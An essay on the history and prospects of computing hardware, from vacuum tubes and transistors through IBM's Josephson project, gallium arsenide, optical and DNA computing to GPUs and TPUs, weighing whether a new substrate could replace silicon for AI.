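Concerns about moral status could also limit the size of these systems, since regulators or the companies themselves could restrict larger human organoids if they might be conscious. Hartung thinks today's experiments are far from that point, while Haussler says replacing computers with lab-grown brain tissue would raise serious ethical issues, especially with human organoids.

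### Drug testing and disease research

Laboratories already use these systems to study the brain. Researchers can grow neurons from patients with a disease, test whether they learn as well as healthy neurons, and see whether a drug changes the result. UC Santa Cruz says this research could help explain conditions such as Alzheimer's disease, stroke and autism, and Haussler says his team's goal is to advance brain research and treatment, not to replace computers.

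Kagan says that at least 93% of clinical trials of neuropsychiatric drugs fail. Researchers often test such drugs first on neurons in a dish that receive no outside input. His team has found that neurons respond differently to drugs when they are playing a game. A culture that plays Pong badly can still be useful for testing drugs, as long as its results are consistent enough to show whether a drug changes them.

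## From vacuum tubes to transistors and integrated circuits

Makers of hearing aids were selling transistor models by early 1953, months before the first transistor computer ran. By 1960, engineers were designing new computers entirely with transistors. Similarly, drug researchers may pay for living neurons long before the neurons work well as computers.

The move from vacuum tubes to transistors and integrated circuits is the best precedent for replacing silicon. Mainstream computing has changed its basic hardware four times since the 1940s: from relays to vacuum tubes, from tubes to separate transistors, from separate transistors to integrated circuits, and, in large computers, from bipolar circuits to CMOS. Only the first two changes replaced the substrate. The last two kept the transistor and changed how manufacturers made and connected it, but they still show how long new hardware takes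 to spread.

### How the four changes happened

A relay is a switch that an electromagnet opens and closes. Its metal contact has to move, which takes several thousandths of a second. In a vacuum tube, a heated electrode gives off electrons, and a small voltage on a metal grid controls how many cross to the other side. No solid part moves, so tubes can switch at least a thousand times faster than relays.

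Lee de Forest made the first tube with a grid in 1906, for use in radio. John Atanasoff and Clifford Berry had built a tube machine for solving equations by 1942, and the general-purpose ENIAC followed a few years later. UNIVAC I, the first commercial success, reached its first customer in 1951 and sold 46 units. By then American engineers had almost stopped building large relay computers.

Bell Labs demonstrated the transistor, which controls a current inside a solid semiconductor, in December 1947. Researchers at Manchester University showed a prototype computer with 92 transistors in November 1953, according to *1953*, an entry in the Computer History Museum's history of semiconductors. The British company Metropolitan-Vickers built six machines based on the Manchester design and used them itself from 1956. According to the University of Auckland, transistors became widely available in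 1958, and computer makers adopted them immediately. Philco was the first to sell a new transistor computer, and IBM had large commercial successes with machines it launched in 1959.

Historians disagree about which computer was the first to use only transistors, though the choice changes the dates by only a few years. The Manchester machine and TRADIC, which Bell Labs built for the US Air Force in 1954, both kept a few tubes to generate their clock signals. Hackaday's *First Transistor Computer Reborn* (2025) lists three other candidates, including a missile guidance computer.

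An integrated circuit puts many transistors and their wiring on one piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments made one in 1958, and his company built a small demonstration computer from such circuits for the Air Force in 1961. In 1968 the computer-maker DEC released the PDP-8/I, an integrated-circuit version of a successful small computer. IBM switched its main line of large computers to integrated circuits in about 1970.

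CMOS took much longer to reach large computers. Their fast bipolar circuits drew current constantly, and the biggest machines needed water cooling. CMOS uses transistors in complementary pairs, so one of each pair is off when the circuit is idle and current flows mainly during switching. Frank Wanlass and Chih-Tang Sah described it in 1963, but the early circuits were slow. Manufacturers used them in watches and calculators, and from about 1975 in small processors. IBM began selling CMOS versions of its large computers in 1994, and in 1998 a new model overtook the last bipolar machines.

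In the table, the lead time runs from the laboratory device to the displacement of the old technology.

| Change | Laboratory device | First computer | Commercial success | Old technology displaced | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relays to tubes | 1906 | 1942 | 1951 | Early 1950s | About 45 years |
| Tubes to transistors | 1947 | 1953 | 1959 | 1960 | 13 years |
| Separate transistors to integrated circuits | 1958 | 1961 | 1968 | About 1970 | 12 years |
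| Bipolar to CMOS, in large computers | 1963 | About 1975 (small processors) | 1994 | 1998 | 35 years |

The tube's long lead time is partly due to a lack of demand, since hardly anyone tried to build an electronic computer before the late 1930s. The first three changes each took roughly 7 to 10 years from the first computer built on the new substrate to wide use. At that pace, a substrate could be in wide use by 2036 only if someone has already built a working computer with it.

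A new substrate today may take even longer. These lead times come from technologies that succeeded, and the industry they took over was tiny. The IBM 701, a leading tube computer, sold only 19 units in three years of production, according to the Computer History Museum. A single company can now ship hundreds of thousands of AI accelerators in a quarter.

### Why the transistor won

Transistors cost more than tubes at first. PBS's *The First Transistorized Computer* (1999) puts the price of a transistor at $20 and a tube at $1. TRADIC, which performed about a million logical operations per second, was also slightly slower than the tube computers of its day.

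The transistor's great advantage was low power use. A tube needs a hot electrode, while a transistor works at room temperature. The transistorized computer TRADIC used less than 100 watts, which The Computer Museum History Center puts at a twentieth of the power used by comparable tube machines.

The savings on electricity would have taken about 40 years to cover the added cost of the transistors, though. TRADIC had about 700 transistors, which added about $13,000 to the cost if each replaced one tube. Running continuously, the computer would have saved about 1,900 watts, or 17,000 kilowatt-hours a year, worth about $330 at 2 cents per kilowatt-hour. Cheaper cooling and fewer replacement parts would have shortened the payback period, but an ordinary office had little reason to switch quickly.

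The Air Force had a better reason to use transistors than saving electricity. TRADIC took up 3 cubic feet and used 100 watts, so the computer and its power supply could fit in an aircraft. A lighter version later replaced an analogue computer for navigation and bombing in a C-131. Transistors also gave hearing-aid users smaller devices that needed new batteries less often, which was worth far more to them than the price of the electricity.

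Reliability took longer to achieve. The Manchester team's larger computer of 1955 ran for an average of only 1.5 hours without an error, partly because of bad early batches of transistors, according to History of Information's *Manchester's Experimental Transistor Computer*. By contrast, only 17 of TRADIC's roughly 10,700 transistors and diodes failed in two years of continuous running, according to *CED in the History of Media Technology*, on the hobbyist site CED Magic. That is about one failure every six weeks, whereas a tube failed every day or two in ENIAC, which had some 18,000 of them.

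Early customers therefore paid for manufacturers to learn how to make good transistors. The military and the space programme did the same for integrated circuits, buying nearly all of the first ones for missiles and the Apollo guidance computer. Tuomi argues in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that semiconductor technology developed under unusual economic conditions, which is a reason to be cautious about applying its record to other technologies.

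Transistors were also easy to adopt because they did the same logical job as tubes. In both, a small signal controls a larger current, so engineers can use either as a switch in the same circuits for adding numbers and storing bits. Semiconductors were already doing part of this work in SEAC, a US government computer completed in 1950, which used 10,500 germanium diodes and only 747 tubes.

Computer-makers could keep their designs and their customers' programs as they moved from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits. IBM's 7090 was a transistor version of its 709 tube computer, and engineers at first called it the 709T. DEC built the PDP-8 with separate transistors in 1965 and with integrated circuits in 1968, and in 1975 the chip-maker Intersil put a compatible processor on a single CMOS chip. Programs could largely carry over between all three. Quantum computers and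 living neurons, by contrast, can't run existing AI software as it stands.

### The cost of computing since 1850

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus tested whether these changes made the cost of computing fall faster. He collected data on 253 devices, from pencil-and-paper arithmetic to the personal computers of 2006. He measured their speed relative to a person who can add two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiply them in 80. His costs include the purchase price, interest, wear and running expenses, adjusted for inflation.

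By this measure, computing became about 7 trillion times cheaper between 1850 and 2006. Almost all the improvement came after the Second World War. Mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as capable as a skilled clerk. Nordhaus describes a 1946 Tokyo contest in which an abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four events out of five.

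The table gives his estimates by period. The rates are logarithmic, so 69% a year means that the cost halves every year.

| Period | Main new hardware | Fall in cost per year | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | Mechanical calculators, relays | 0.6% | 115 years |
| 1945–1955 | Vacuum tubes | 45% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | Transistors | 43% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | Integrated circuits | 36% | 1.9 years |
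| 1975–1985 | Microprocessors | 22% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | Faster microprocessors | 74% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | Faster microprocessors | 61% | 1.1 years |

Electronics changed the trend enormously. The best estimate for the break is 1944, although the data are also consistent with neighbouring years. Vacuum tubes account for only part of the change, because engineers were also learning to store programs in a computer's memory, a change of architecture. Still, this is good evidence that a new substrate can sometimes raise the growth rate rather than just sustain it.

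No such jump followed the transistor or the integrated circuit. The estimated rate fell slightly in both decades, but by much less than the margin of error. The next clear acceleration came after 1985, when the industry had been using integrated circuits for nearly 20 years. Nordhaus attributes the gains of the last three decades in his data to improvements in one underlying technology, the microprocessor.

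The slow decade before 1985 and the fast one after it may partly reflect which machines were in the sample. Small personal computers entered it in this period, and the performance tests also changed. Over both decades, the cost fell by an average of 48% a year, close to the rate from 1945 to 1955.

Joining different tests could also have distorted the series. To check this, Nordhaus had a colleague time a modern computer on simple additions and multiplications. It was 4.7 × 10¹¹ times as fast as a person, compared with 4.1 × 10¹¹ in his series. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* notes that a chart in the 2001 version of his study seems to have its vertical axis wrong by about seven orders of magnitude, though such an error would not affect growth rates.

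### Kurzweil's five paradigms

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) turned the same history into a general law. He described five paradigms of computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each improves quickly and then flattens out in an S-shaped curve. He argued that "each time one paradigm runs out of steam, another picks up the pace", so computing as a whole keeps growing exponentially. If he is right, forecasters should expect a successor to silicon chips even if they can't say which one.

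Kurzweil's evidence is a chart of speed per $1,000 for 49 "famous" calculators and computers. He found that speed per $1,000 doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

Choosing machines by fame produces a poor sample, because people tend to remember the most advanced machines of their time. *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023), an investor's update of the chart, describes each dot as the frontier of its day. A new technology therefore appears on the chart only once it has caught up with the old one. The Manchester transistor computer, with its expensive parts and frequent errors, would be left out, and omitting such machines makes each change of technology look smoother than it was.

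Some of the early machines are also hard to compare with computers. The chart starts with the tabulator from the 1890 US census, which Nordhaus notes could count but not subtract, multiply or divide. Kurzweil's example of a relay machine is Robinson, a secret British code-breaking device from the Second World War that was never sold and so had no market price. The source list for a later version of the chart, *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, consists largely of online chronologies.

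These choices matter most for the early years. Doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950 would make computing about 10,000 times cheaper. Nordhaus's rates make it only about 12 times cheaper, with nearly all of the improvement after 1945. He warns that his early data are crude and that some estimates of performance differ by a factor of three, but an error of that size is far too small to explain the gap.

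The timing doesn't fit well either with the usual story that transistors arrived because engineers could not shrink tubes any further. Bell Labs made its first transistor in 1947, when tube computers were just beginning. ETHW's *Milestones:Manchester University "Baby" Computer and its Derivatives, 1948-1951* dates the first working general-purpose computer with a stored program to 1948. Tube computing was getting cheaper by 45% a year when transistors began to compete with it. CMOS fits Kurzweil's account better, since heat was limiting bipolar machines, but by then CMOS had been in development for 30 years.

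Kurzweil could reply that his law predicts steady growth across each change of technology, which is roughly what Nordhaus found from 1945 to 1975. Tubes might have stalled in the 1960s if transistors had not replaced them. This is plausible, but it shows only that the replacements were useful, not that the approaching limits of one technology cause the next to be ready in time.

The slowdown in processors since the mid-2000s offers a more recent test. Until about 2004, engineers could shrink transistors without increasing the power used per unit of chip area, so they could keep raising the speed. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, measured how the cost of general-purpose processors changed after this scaling ended. The cost had halved about every 1.5 years between 2000 and 2005, but took 3.4 years to halve in the next decade, and would take about 21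 years at the 2015 to 2022 rate. The 21-year figure averages four benchmarks, including one that showed costs rising, and without that benchmark the halving time is about eight years. No new substrate took over, although GPUs continued to improve faster than general-purpose processors.

Kurzweil expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019. He thought it "obvious" that three-dimensional circuits would come next and gave carbon nanotubes as an example. Manufacturers now stack memory in three dimensions, but they make it from silicon.

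Kurzweil also predicted that by about 2023, $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, a newsletter essay, the true figure was about a hundred times lower, even in Kurzweil's own data. Nvidia's B200 performs about 5 × 10¹³ 16-bit operations per second for each $1,000 of its total cost, which is 400 times fewer than he predicted. Using Nvidia's headline figure for 4-bit numbers reduces the shortfall to a factor of about 50.

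Kurzweil's supporters see the same history as a success. The forum post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* describes his trend as essentially unbroken through 2023. A hundredfold error is easy to overlook on a chart covering more than a dozen orders of magnitude, but for an AI forecaster it amounts to more than 16 years of progress if computing per dollar doubles every 2.5 years.

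Critics have also had trouble forecasting from curves. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argued that a chain of S-curves forms part of a larger S-curve, which must also flatten. That may well be true, but it doesn't tell us when the larger curve will flatten. For Moore's law, he allowed for at most an eightfold increase in transistors per processor. Intel's largest processor at the time had about 3 billion, which implies a limit of about 25 billion. The B200 has 208 billion, spread over two pieces of silicon.

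Five paradigms give only four changes, which is too few to establish a law. If a successor had only an even chance of arriving in time on each occasion, all four would still do so one time in 16. The four cases also aren't independent, since each new technology drew on the same industry, customers and research laboratories as the one before. Even a perfect record for computing as a whole would not mean that any particular candidate had good odds. To estimate those odds, a forecaster also has to count the technologies that companies backed and later abandoned, such as Josephson junctions and gallium arsenide.

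## Josephson junctions, gallium arsenide and other replacements that did not arrive

IBM spent almost 20 years trying to build computers from superconducting switches instead of silicon transistors, and gave up in 1983 without a product. Ten years later the supercomputer designer Seymour Cray delivered a machine made with gallium arsenide, but his company went bankrupt without selling one. Both technologies worked in the laboratory and switched faster than the silicon of their day.

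### IBM's Josephson computer

In 1962 Brian Josephson, a graduate student at Cambridge, calculated that electron pairs could cross a very thin insulating layer between two superconductors without resistance. This structure is now called a Josephson junction. It carries current with no voltage across it until the current passes a critical value. A voltage of about 3 millivolts then appears across the junction and diverts the current into an output wire. To trigger the switch, engineers send a signal through a nearby control wire, whose magnetic field lowers the critical current.

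Juri Matisoo began working on such switches at IBM in 1964 and soon had one that switched in under a nanosecond. By the late 1970s IBM's logic circuits took as little as 13 trillionths of a second per step, according to *Superconductivity at IBM* (Gallagher, Harris and Ketchen, 2012), a history partly written by members of the project. Silicon chips did not match this until the 90-nanometre generation of about 2003. The switches also used little power, so engineers could pack them tightly and shorten the wires between them.

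Physics Today reported in June 1978 that Matisoo hoped for a computer 10 to 50 times faster than IBM's fastest model, the 3033. The 3033 took 58 nanoseconds per machine cycle, the time needed for its simplest instruction.

The National Security Agency wanted a faster computer to break Soviet codes, and from late 1972 it paid about a quarter of the project's costs. At its peak in the early 1980s, the project employed about 125 people and cost $20 million a year, according to *Between research and development* (Mody, 2016), which puts the total cost at about $250 million in 2016 prices.

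IBM had tried superconductors before. By the end of 1956 it had about 100 people working on the cryotron, an earlier superconducting switch. Some cryotrons were up to 100 times slower than expected, and IBM never learned to make large circuits from them reliably. It ended the work in 1965, by which time magnetic memory had become the better prospect.

### Resetting, memory and manufacturing

A Josephson switch stayed on after its control signal ended. IBM therefore powered its chips with a current that reversed direction every cycle and turned off all the switches as it passed through zero. If the current reversed too quickly, a switch occasionally turned straight back on in the opposite direction, which engineers called punchthrough.

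Slower reversals made punchthrough much rarer but left less time for computing. Gallagher and colleagues estimate that a large machine could perhaps have spent half a nanosecond of a 2-nanosecond cycle on the reversal. Halving both times would probably have caused too many errors, so the team saw no practical way to make the cycle much shorter than 1 nanosecond.

Memory was harder still. Each cell stored a 1 as a current circulating in a superconducting loop, which can hold magnetic flux only in whole units:

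inductance × current ≈ 2.07 × 10⁻¹⁵ webers

A loop's inductance is the flux it produces per unit of current, and it falls roughly in proportion to the loop's size. A loop half as wide therefore needs about twice the current to store the same bit, which makes the memory hard to shrink. IBM wanted a chip that held about 4,000 bits and could be read in a nanosecond, but it never found a robust design.

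The logic circuits did better. In the early 1980s the team connected three chips along the slowest path of a planned computer and ran them at 3.7 nanoseconds per cycle, nearly 16 times faster than the 3033. But they had no working memory chip, so in its place they used a long wire that delayed the signal by a nanosecond.

Manufacturing also improved. The early circuits used lead alloys, which did not withstand repeated cooling and warming well, so IBM changed one layer to niobium. By mid-1983, its development line in East Fishkill, New York, met most of its targets for consistency. Gallagher and colleagues conclude that manufacturing was not why the project stopped.

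### The decision to stop

In 1980 IBM asked Emerson Pugh to compare Josephson chips with the silicon chips it could expect over the next 15 years. His committee estimated that a Josephson chip might someday be three to six times as fast for the same power. It also found that engineers had shrunk silicon circuits without the overheating that people had feared when the Josephson project began.

Twelve of the 15 members of a later task force voted to cancel. Joseph Logue, who had helped IBM adopt transistors and integrated circuits, was one of the three who disagreed, because he thought the project was so badly managed that nobody could tell whether the technology worked. IBM put him in charge for two years, and then Pugh repeated the comparison. The prospects looked clearly worse, partly because fixing punchthrough would slow the chips down. IBM cancelled the project on 23 September 1983, when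 it expected a roughly threefold advantage at launch that would probably shrink afterwards.

Logue's objection is fair, but work in Japan makes it less persuasive. The Japanese government funded Josephson computing from 1981 to 1989, and Fujitsu demonstrated a 4-kilobit memory in 1988. By then IBM had a slightly larger silicon memory that could be read in under a nanosecond at room temperature. A Japanese government laboratory later built a complete four-chip computer with 26,000 junctions, which it said could run a billion instructions per second, according to Tech Monitor. Intel's 486 processor of 1989 had 1.2 million transistors on one chip.

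### Gallium arsenide and the Cray-3

Gallium arsenide is a semiconductor, so engineers can make transistors from it. Electrons in it are about five times as mobile as in silicon, meaning they pick up speed more readily when a voltage is applied. Cray expected this to make his circuits three times as fast. The Cray-3 would also have four times as many processors as his previous machine, the Cray-2, so he expected it to be 12 times as fast overall.

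Gallium arsenide loses part of its advantage as transistors shrink. Keyes (1992), in *The Future of Solid-State Electronics*, explains that voltages have not fallen as fast as dimensions, so electric fields inside small transistors are very strong. In strong fields, electrons reach a maximum average speed, so extra mobility helps much less.

Gallium arsenide was also difficult to manufacture. Silicon grows a tough insulating layer when it oxidises, and gallium arsenide has no equivalent. Its crystals were of uneven quality, and Cray said in 1988, "It's like working with potatoes." Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Silicon's Speedier Cousins* (1989) reported that gallium arsenide chips came on 3-inch wafers, with 4-inch wafers on the way, while silicon manufacturers had long used 5-inch wafers, which have nearly three times the area of 3-inch ones. Even the Cray-3 used silicon for its memory.

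Cray started the project in 1985 at Cray Research, which moved it into a separate company, Cray Computer, in 1989. Cray Computer eventually bought its own chip factory and then spent more time getting enough working chips from it, according to Smith (1995), in *Cash-Starved Cray Computer Closes, Seeks Chapter 11*. The company also needed special robots to assemble the tiny modules.

The Cray-3's only customer, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, cancelled its $30 million order in December 1991 after the machine's maker missed a testing deadline. The lab instead bought a C90 from Cray Research, which used silicon and had about the same price and performance. By then the Cray-3 had cost more than $200 million, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Lab Cancels Supercomputer in Blow to Cray*.

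In May 1993 the company lent a Cray-3 to the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado. It had four processors, a quarter of the planned maximum, and a 480-megahertz clock, the fastest of any supercomputer then available. NCAR used it for climate and ocean simulations and found that the machine's square-root circuit gave a wrong answer for one input in about 65,000. The company fixed the fault but never sold a machine, and it filed for bankruptcy in March 1995.

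Gallium arsenide was only part of the reason Cray Computer closed. Military spending fell after the Cold War, and customers were turning to machines built from many cheap microprocessors. Steve Gombosi, who worked on the Cray-3, recalls in *Cray-3 and Cray-4 Range* that the company was about a month from selling its next model when it closed. A few sales might have kept it going, but it alone would still have had to pay for improving gallium arsenide chips. Gordon Bell, a leading computer designer, told the Los Angeles Times, "You have to make all the inventions yourself and fund them yourself."

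### Optical computing

Light beams can cross without disturbing each other, which is useful for communication but a problem for logic, where one signal has to control another. Electrons interact much more easily because they carry charge. In 1970 Physics Today described an analysis by IBM physicists Robert Keyes and J. A. Armstrong, who found that all known schemes for purely optical logic needed very high energies.

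Optimism about optical computing returned in the 1980s. Keyes (2009) recalls in *The Long-lived Transistor* that the *New York Times* ran the headline "Light, Not Electricity, Key to New Computers" in October 1985. AT&T's laboratory announced an optical computer in 1990, and the *Wall Street Journal* asked whether it was the next frontier or "just a nutty idea". No general-purpose optical computer reached the market. Optics succeeded in communication instead, and fibres now carry most long-distance data and much of the traffic inside data centres.

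### DNA computing

In 1994 Leonard Adleman, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, used DNA to solve a small route-finding puzzle. The task was to get from one specified city to another on a given set of one-way flights, visiting each of seven cities exactly once.

Adleman gave each city a sequence of 20 DNA letters. For each flight, he made a strand that combined the second half of the departure city's sequence with the first half of the destination's. He then added strands that stuck to the city sequences and held connecting flights together end to end. In a test tube, trillions of strands joined into possible routes at the same time.

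Adleman then copied only the routes with the right start and finish, kept those 140 letters long (seven cities of 20 letters each), and extracted the ones that contained every city. Some DNA remained, so a valid route existed. The laboratory work took about a week, although a person can solve the puzzle with pencil and paper.

This parallelism was expected to scale up. Adleman calculated that one joule could power about 2 × 10¹⁹ joining operations, 8 million times the number of 16-bit operations an Nvidia B200 performs per joule. But the method has to physically make every candidate route, and the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of cities. The computer scientist Juris Hartmanis soon calculated that a 200-city version would need DNA weighing more than the Earth.

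In 2002 Adleman's group used DNA to solve a logic puzzle with about a million possible answers, which an ordinary computer could check in a fraction of a second. Researchers have since concentrated on storing data in DNA and on molecular circuits that work inside cells or medical tests, where an electronic computer is a poor substitute.

### Keyes's criteria

Keyes asked in 1985 what these failed devices lacked. Spencer (1986), in *computer devices*, a post to an online discussion group, summarises his answer.

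Every circuit weakens and distorts its signals. If each step loses 5% of a signal, only 36% is left after 20 steps. Digital machines avoid this by restoring the signal at every step, so 0.95 becomes 1 again. To do this reliably, a device needs high gain, meaning a small input controls a much larger output. It must also tolerate variation, because no factory can make millions of parts exactly alike.

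Low gain and variation between switches make each other worse. Suppose the supply current of a Josephson switch is set at 90% of the average critical current, so that a small control signal can trigger it. On IBM's development line, critical currents within a chip varied by 10% to 15% in either direction, so some switches would turn on with no signal at all. Reducing the supply to 70% would keep those switches off, but the control signal would then have to lower the critical current by 30% in an average switch and by 39% in one whose critical current was 15% above average.

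The table applies Keyes's main criteria to both technologies.

| Criterion | Josephson switch, IBM's design | Gallium arsenide transistor |
|---|---|---|
| High gain | No | Yes |
| Tolerates variation | Poorly | Less well than silicon, because the switching voltage depends on one thin layer |
| Restores signals to a common standard | Only partly, because the output depends on the switch | Yes |
| Turns off without a separate reset | No | Yes |
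| Can turn a 1 into a 0 | Not directly | Yes |

In a later paper, *Component variability as a limit in digital electronics* (2008), Keyes argued that variation between components explains why every large effort to replace the transistor with another solid-state device had failed. Gallagher and colleagues disagree about Josephson junctions, since IBM's factory met most of its targets. The two views are closer than they seem, because the memory chip failed partly because its design left so little room for error that even fairly consistent junctions were not consistent enough.

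The criteria are less impressive for forecasting. Keyes published them two years after IBM cancelled its Josephson project, and in 1975 he had called Josephson devices "the most likely candidate" for much faster computers. Gallium arsenide meets most of the criteria but still failed in supercomputers. The criteria help identify devices that will not work in large numbers, but a device that meets them can still be too expensive.

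### Competing with future silicon

The estimates of the Josephson computer's advantage fell as IBM changed what it was comparing the machine with.

| Year | Silicon used for comparison | Expected speed advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | A computer already on sale | 10 to 50 times |
| 1980 | Chips projected over the next 15 years | 3 to 6 times |
| 1983 | Machines expected at launch | About 3 times |

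The first figure is for whole computers and the second for chips, so the table shows only a rough trend. Still, much of the early advantage came from comparing a future machine with an existing one. IBM's researchers knew that silicon would improve, but they expected heat to slow it down.

A forecaster can correct for this with a simple formula:

advantage at launch = advantage today ÷ 2^(years to launch ÷ silicon's doubling time)

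If silicon doubles its performance for the same price every 2.5 years, a rival's 50-fold advantage lasts 14 years, a tenfold advantage 8 years and a threefold advantage 4 years. The Cray-3 took eight years from first design to delivery. Silicon was also improving faster then. Nordhaus estimated that the cost of computing halved every 0.9 years from 1985 to 1995. At that rate, a threefold cost advantage would have lasted 17 months.

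The formula assumes that the new device does not improve, which is too pessimistic because a new technology can improve faster than the old one, as transistors did. But silicon chip-makers could fund each improvement with sales of the previous generation, while IBM's Josephson team depended on funding from IBM and the National Security Agency. To replace an established technology, a new one needs either a very large initial lead or customers who will pay for it while it is still worse at ordinary computing.

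### Second chances

Gallium arsenide found customers outside computing. In 1989 it was already going into radar for a new American fighter aircraft. Manufacturers now use it in mobile phone radio amplifiers, lasers and satellite solar cells. TriQuint, which supplied digital gallium arsenide chips to the US military in the 1980s, became a large maker of phone amplifiers. These markets kept the material in production for decades, but phones still use silicon chips for computing.

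The IBM physicist Rolf Landauer, who doubted many proposed rivals to the transistor, wrote that companies abandon such technologies with the "knowledge that the decision may not last forever". Josephson junctions are a good example, because IBM and Google now build qubits from them. Researchers have also developed superconducting logic that represents bits as brief pulses and resets itself, which removes the punchthrough problem. In 2012, Gallagher and colleagues still considered fast superconducting memory an unsolved problem.

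In June 2025 the start-up Snowcap Compute announced $23 million in funding for superconducting AI chips, and planned to make a first basic chip by the end of 2026. It expected its chips to have about 25 times the performance per watt of the best existing chips, even after counting the energy for cooling. This estimate again compares a future product with today's silicon. As with other low-power chips, the energy saving would matter mainly to companies that cannot get enough electricity.

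Photonic chips, which compute with light, are further along. In April 2025 engineers at Lightmatter reported in *Nature* that their processor could run standard neural networks, including the language model BERT, at close to the accuracy of ordinary digital hardware. It performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on about 80 watts, or 0.8 trillion per joule. A B200 performs three times as many per joule. The photonic chip multiplies in analogue form but uses ordinary electronics for memory and the remaining steps, so it has many of the same overheads as analogue memory arrays in converting signals between analogue and digital.

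Optical technology is advancing faster in the connections between chips. In March 2025 Nvidia announced network switches with optical parts built in beside the silicon, for delivery in late 2025 and 2026. It said they would use 3.5 times less power than switches with separate optical modules. Such switches make large groups of accelerators cheaper to run, which strengthens silicon's position.

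## The move to GPUs, and how far silicon can still go

The hardware change that helped AI most was the move from CPUs to GPUs, which changed the architecture of the chips but kept the silicon. In the 2000s, researchers began training neural networks on GPUs, which chip-makers had designed for video games. A game needs the colours of about a million pixels many times a second, and the chip can calculate each one independently. A GPU therefore has many simple arithmetic circuits working in parallel, whereas a CPU has a few complicated ones. Matrix multiplication also suits a GPU, because each number in the result can be calculated independently.

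### From video games to AlexNet

From about 2001, programmers could write short programs for GPUs, called shaders, that set the colour of each pixel. In *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2005), Steinkraus, Buck and Simard used shaders to train a small network to recognise handwritten digits. They stored the network's numbers as pictures, so that drawing a new picture carried out one step of the calculation.

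An Nvidia card trained their largest network only about 1.5 times as fast as a CPU running a well-tuned Intel library. The card was 3.3 times as fast as a simple program on the same CPU, but the library made the CPU itself 2.2 times as fast. A card from Nvidia's rival ATI was faster still, but its 24-bit numbers were too coarse for the tiny adjustments that training needs, and the finished network made about twice as many errors.

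The economic argument was stronger. Steinkraus and colleagues wrote that using dedicated hardware for machine learning "typically ends up in disaster", because it is expensive, soon out of date and short of software. A high-end GPU, by contrast, cost $200 to $500, and each new generation ran the old code faster. They correctly expected the advantage over CPUs to grow. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* reported in 2009 that a GPU trained large networks up to 70 times as fast as a dual-core CPU. By then, Nvidia's CUDA, released in 2007, let programmers use the company's GPUs without having to express their calculations as graphics operations.

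*Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010) put the speedup from using GPUs at more than 40 times. By Coyle and Hampton's figures, the cost of computing on general-purpose processors was then halving about every 3.4 years, so a 40-fold speedup at a similar price equalled about 18 years of ordinary progress. The measured speedup depends on how well programmers tuned the CPU version, as the 2005 experiment showed, but even a tenfold speedup would have equalled about 11 years.

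In September 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest with AlexNet, a network with 60 million weights. The right label was missing from AlexNet's top five guesses for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. Training took less than a week on two gaming GPUs that had cost $500 each at launch. The team sped up training with "a very efficient GPU implementation", according to their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*.

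AlexNet came seven years after the 2005 experiment, and by 2015 researchers were routinely using GPUs. The transistor took only a little longer, 13 years, to go from the laboratory to displacing tubes. But GPUs were already being manufactured and sold throughout those seven years, and the delay came mostly from software, data and a lack of interest in neural networks.

### Google's first TPU

The next change of architecture took Google 15 months once it had a clear need. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) report in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* that Google had considered special chips since 2006, but had always found that the few programs able to use them could run almost free on spare machines. In 2013 it projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, its data centres would have to double in size. It then designed the TPU, a chip for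 running trained networks, and had it working in its data centres by 2015.

The core of the TPU is a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers for 8-bit whole numbers. The chip loads weights into the grid, and data then flows across it from one multiplier to the next, which avoids many memory accesses. Control circuits take up only 2% of the chip.

On Google's workload, the TPU was on average 15 to 30 times as fast as an Intel CPU and an Nvidia K80 GPU of the time, and it performed 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt. The comparison favored the TPU because Google needed answers within strict time limits, which kept the GPU from processing large batches, and because the test left out a newer Nvidia design that lacked protection against memory errors. Google kept buying GPUs for training.

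None of the gain came from better transistors. The TPU and the K80 used the same 28-nanometre manufacturing process, and Intel's CPU used a more advanced one. The TPU also plugged into existing servers, and programs written in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, could run on either a TPU or a GPU. Developers of a new substrate would have to build the factories and much of the software as well as the chip.

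### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Its main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but CPUs spent too much time moving numbers in and out of memory to train deep networks. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores to teach a network to recognise cats. A year later another group did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

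Hardware was only one cause of the delay. AlexNet also needed 1.2 million labelled photographs and better training methods. The 2010 work on handwritten digits is clearer evidence of hardware's effect, because it used an algorithm its authors called "ancient" and still beat every previous result, including results from much more complicated methods. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know how a failed idea would have done on different machines.

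GPUs may now favour some ideas in the same way. Hooker cites capsule networks, an alternative design for computer vision that runs reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and TPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that transformers may similarly be crowding out text diffusion models, which refine a whole passage at once instead of adding one word at a time. So a spiking chip or quantum computer that runs today's models badly could still be useful for AI if it suits a method that nobody has yet tried at scale.

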